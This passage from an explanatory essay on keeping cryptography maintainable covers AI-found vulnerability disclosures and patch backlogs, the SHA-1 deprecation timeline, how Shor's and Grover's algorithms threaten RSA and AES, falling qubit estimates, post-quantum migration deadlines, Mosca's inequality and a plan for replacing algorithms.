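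However, Mosk could measure only disclosed flaws. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, whereas Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. He also did not observe whether users installed the fixes. He did find that attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, but the number they exploited did not change, so much of the drop in that share comes from the increase in disclosures.

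*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) also found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix across a decade of public records. Most worryingly, of the 1,611 entries on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models, VulnCheck counted only 27 with a released patch by 21 July 2026. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic had not updated the list since launching it in May. On this evidence, large companies are keeping up with the flaws they publish, but a backlog is growing elsewhere, and nobody can measure it well.

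### New software and old equipment

In an April 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier predicted that AI would favour the defender in new software, which developers can search for flaws and repair before release. His prediction included "instant software", which an AI writes for one user on demand, because attackers usually can't get a copy to study.

Schneier was less confident about legacy software. Many cameras, cars and industrial controllers have no security team behind them, and some can't be patched. Large organisations test patches before installing them, because a bad update can stop the business. He suggested that AI could speed this up by testing patches on a simulated copy of the customer's systems. Licences may also have to change, because only the vendor decides when a customer gets a fix.

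If nobody can repair a device, its owner can put a filter in front of it that blocks known attacks. A filter is a detector, so attackers can adapt to it, but it may hold them off long enough for the owner to replace the device. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on network equipment that its makers no longer support. According to VulnCheck, a second directive recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. Few organisations could patch every machine that quickly by hand, so in practice they would need automatic updates.

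Old flaws remain valuable to attackers because old equipment stays in use. Cisco Talos' *dont swing at everything* reports that 46% of the flaws attackers were actively exploiting halfway through 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

### SHA-1 gave twelve years of warning

Installing a defence everywhere doesn't help once somebody breaks the defence itself. The damage depends largely on how much warning people get, and they got a lot with the hash function SHA-1.

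A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which in SHA-1 is 160 bits long. Signature schemes usually sign the fingerprint instead of the file. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. An attacker who can make a harmless file and a harmful one that collide can get somebody to sign the harmless file, then attach the signature to the harmful one. Trying files at random should produce a collision after about 2⁸⁰ attempts, far fewer than the 2¹⁶⁰ possible fingerprints, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones.

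| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | NIST publishes SHA-1 |
| 2005 | Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu describe a way to find collisions in about 2⁶⁹ steps, 2,048 times fewer than expected |
| 2006 | NIST tells US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most signatures by the end of 2010 |
| 2016 | Public certificate authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites |
| 2017 | Marc Stevens and colleagues publish the first collision, two different PDF files, after about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations |
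| 2020 | Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin make a more useful kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins |
| 2022 | NIST announces that SHA-1 must be gone from US government systems by the end of 2030 |

People could even predict roughly when the attack would become affordable. In 2012 Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, estimated that a collision would cost $2.77 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. If an attack costs *A* today and its cost halves every *h* years, it will cost no more than a target worth *V* after

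*h* × log₂(*A*/*V*) years.

Walker's figures halve about every 18 months. For a target worth $173,000, the formula gives 1.5 × 4 = 6 years, so an organisation that needed six years to replace SHA-1 had to start in 2012. The collision came in 2017, slightly before the six years were up.

The replacement was also ready, since NIST had published SHA-2 in 2002. Even so, equipment delayed the switch for some users. In 2016 Mozilla let the payment company Worldpay obtain new SHA-1 certificates after the deadline, because thousands of its card terminals couldn't use anything newer.

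Researchers published collisions for the older hash function MD5 in 2004. Despite this warning, Microsoft still used MD5 in one of its certificate services years later. In 2012 investigators discovered a spying program called Flame that had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as genuine Microsoft software.

SIKE, by contrast, went from candidate standard to useless within a month. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on live web traffic in 2019, but only in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve scheme. When SIKE was broken in 2022, anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break the elliptic-curve scheme to read it. Monitoring would not have helped those users, because there was nothing to detect until the attack appeared.

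### Why a quantum computer breaks RSA but not AES

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, and in 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way to factor on a quantum computer. His method looks for a repeating cycle. To factor 77, for example, start with 12, keep multiplying by 12, and write down the remainder after dividing by 77 each time:

12, 67, 34, 23, 45, 1, and then 12 again.

The cycle has six steps, and the number halfway through it is 34. One less than 34 is 33, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and one more is 35, which shares the factor 7. (Some starting numbers don't work, and then one tries another.)

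The cycle for a real RSA key is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the positions at once. The quantum Fourier transform then makes most wrong answers cancel out, so a measurement reveals the length of the cycle. Repeatedly adding a point on an elliptic curve to itself also produces a cycle, and a version of Shor's method uses this to find the private key.

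The way AES scrambles its input has no known cycle of this kind. The best general quantum attack is Lov Grover's search method of 1996, which takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of keys. AES-128 would need about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. These steps have to happen one after another, and at a million a second they would take about 585,000 years. A million quantum computers working together would be only a thousand times faster, so they would still need about 585 years. AES-256 needs about 2¹²⁸ steps even with Grover's method, so a longer key is enough to restore the security margin.

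### How large a machine it would take

Quantum computers work with qubits, which are so prone to error that a useful machine must use most of them to correct errors in the rest. Estimates of the number of qubits needed have fallen quickly.

| Estimate | What it breaks | Physical qubits | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | Finishes in eight hours |
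| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Better arithmetic and denser storage; takes up to a week |
| Iceberg Quantum, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | More efficient error correction, which needs links between distant qubits |
| Google, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curves | Under 500,000 | A shorter calculation; takes minutes |
| Caltech and the start-up Oratomic, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curves | 10,000 to 26,000 | Atoms that the machine can move around; takes days or longer |

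Each of these designs assumes hardware that nobody has built at that scale. IBM's Condor chip of 2023 had 1,121 qubits, without the error correction that such a calculation needs. The smallest estimates also depend on the newest assumptions, so I would not treat 10,000 qubits as a fixed threshold.

The falling estimates are still a warning like the one for SHA-1. The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of 200 in less than seven years through better theory alone, and the machines are growing at the same time. Future warnings may be less informative, because Google withheld the details of its 2026 method and published only a cryptographic proof that it had one.

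### Deadlines and progress

Governments have set dates for moving to post-quantum schemes such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

| Body | Dates it has announced |
|---|---|
| NIST (draft plan, 2024) | Discourage RSA-2048 and schemes of similar strength after 2030; ban all RSA and elliptic-curve schemes after 2035 |
| US National Security Agency | New equipment for national security systems to support the new schemes from 2027; migration finished by 2035 |
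| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Plans ready by 2028, the most important systems moved by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| European Union | Work under way by the end of 2026, high-risk systems moved by the end of 2030, as many others as feasible by 2035 |
| Google, for its own systems | 2029 |

Key agreement on the web is well ahead of these dates. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key agreement. This was possible because software vendors could make the change without users having to decide anything. Google turned on hybrid key agreement in desktop Chrome in 2024, and Apple did the same in its 2025 operating systems.

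That figure covers only one company's network and only the secrecy of the connection. Nearly all websites still prove their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. The figure is also weak evidence about factories, banks' internal systems or cars, where nobody can switch over half the world's systems with one update.

### Mosca's inequality

Secrecy is more urgent than signatures because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the resulting deadline into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years that migration will take, and *z* the years until the machine arrives. The defender is too late if

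*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 15 years, needs 8 years to migrate, and the machine arrives in year 12. Records the hospital sends in year 8, just before it finishes migrating, must stay secret until year 23, but an attacker who recorded them can read them from year 12, which is 11 years too early.

Starting today doesn't solve this. Records sent today must stay secret until year 15, so even they lose their last three years of protection. To be on time, the hospital would have had to start migrating 11 years ago and finish three years ago. It can still reduce the loss by first moving the links that carry patient records and by not sending records that nobody needs.

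By the same sum, a 2035 deadline gives little assurance for long-lived secrets. An organisation that uses RSA until 2035 to protect secrets that must be kept for 15 years is relying on nobody having a quantum computer that can break it before 2050.

The calculation is different for signatures. An attacker needs the machine at the moment of a login to forge it, so past logins are safe and *x* is effectively zero. But a car that checks its software updates against an RSA key built into a chip may stay on the road for 15 years, so its maker should use the car's lifetime as *x*, even though nothing in the car is secret.

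Nobody knows *z*, and the middle of the experts' range is the wrong value to use. Suppose the machine has a 20% chance of arriving early enough to expose records worth $50 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so spending an extra $2 million to move sooner is worthwhile even though it will probably prove unnecessary.

### A maintenance plan

A defender should decide in advance what would trigger a replacement, because a committee that meets after the bad news will find reasons to wait. The cases above suggest these triggers:

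| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A published attack reduces the work needed, though it is still impractical | Stop choosing the scheme for new products |
| At the current trend, the attack will become affordable before migration could finish | Start migrating now |
| Somebody breaks a close relative of the scheme | Ask a specialist whether the method carries over, and add a second scheme meanwhile |
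| A standards body announces an end date | Write an earlier date into purchasing contracts |
| A maker announces the end of support for a device | Replace the device, or isolate it, before that day |

The second scheme should already be installed and should work differently from the first, as HQC does from ML-KEM. SHA-3 is likewise a backup for SHA-2, with a very different internal design. A backup that exists only as a published standard still has to be tested, bought and installed, which takes up most of the eight years in Mosca's example. For young schemes, running both together in a hybrid is safer, because a sudden break leaves no time to switch.

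Software also has to make the switch possible. The first step is to list where each algorithm is used, including inside purchased products. Programmers should then keep the cryptography in one replaceable part of the program and label each file or message with the algorithm used. Changing a cipher should mean changing only that part, and the team should rehearse the change before it becomes urgent.

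This flexibility also creates a risk. In 2015 researchers showed that many web servers still accepted deliberately weak keys, introduced in the 1990s to comply with US export rules. An attacker between a browser and such a server could trick them into using a weak key and then break it. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, avoids this by allowing only one set of algorithms in each version, so an attacker cannot switch the connection to a weaker set. With either design, the migration is finished only when the old method no longer works.

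The firm with the backups can follow most of this plan easily, because it controls both the program that encrypts the files and the one that restores them. It can add a label to each backup and replace AES in new backups within weeks. But the storage company may have kept copies of the old backups, and re-encrypting the originals doesn't protect those copies. Their security depends on the margin built into the original encryption, which is a good reason to have used a 256-bit key.
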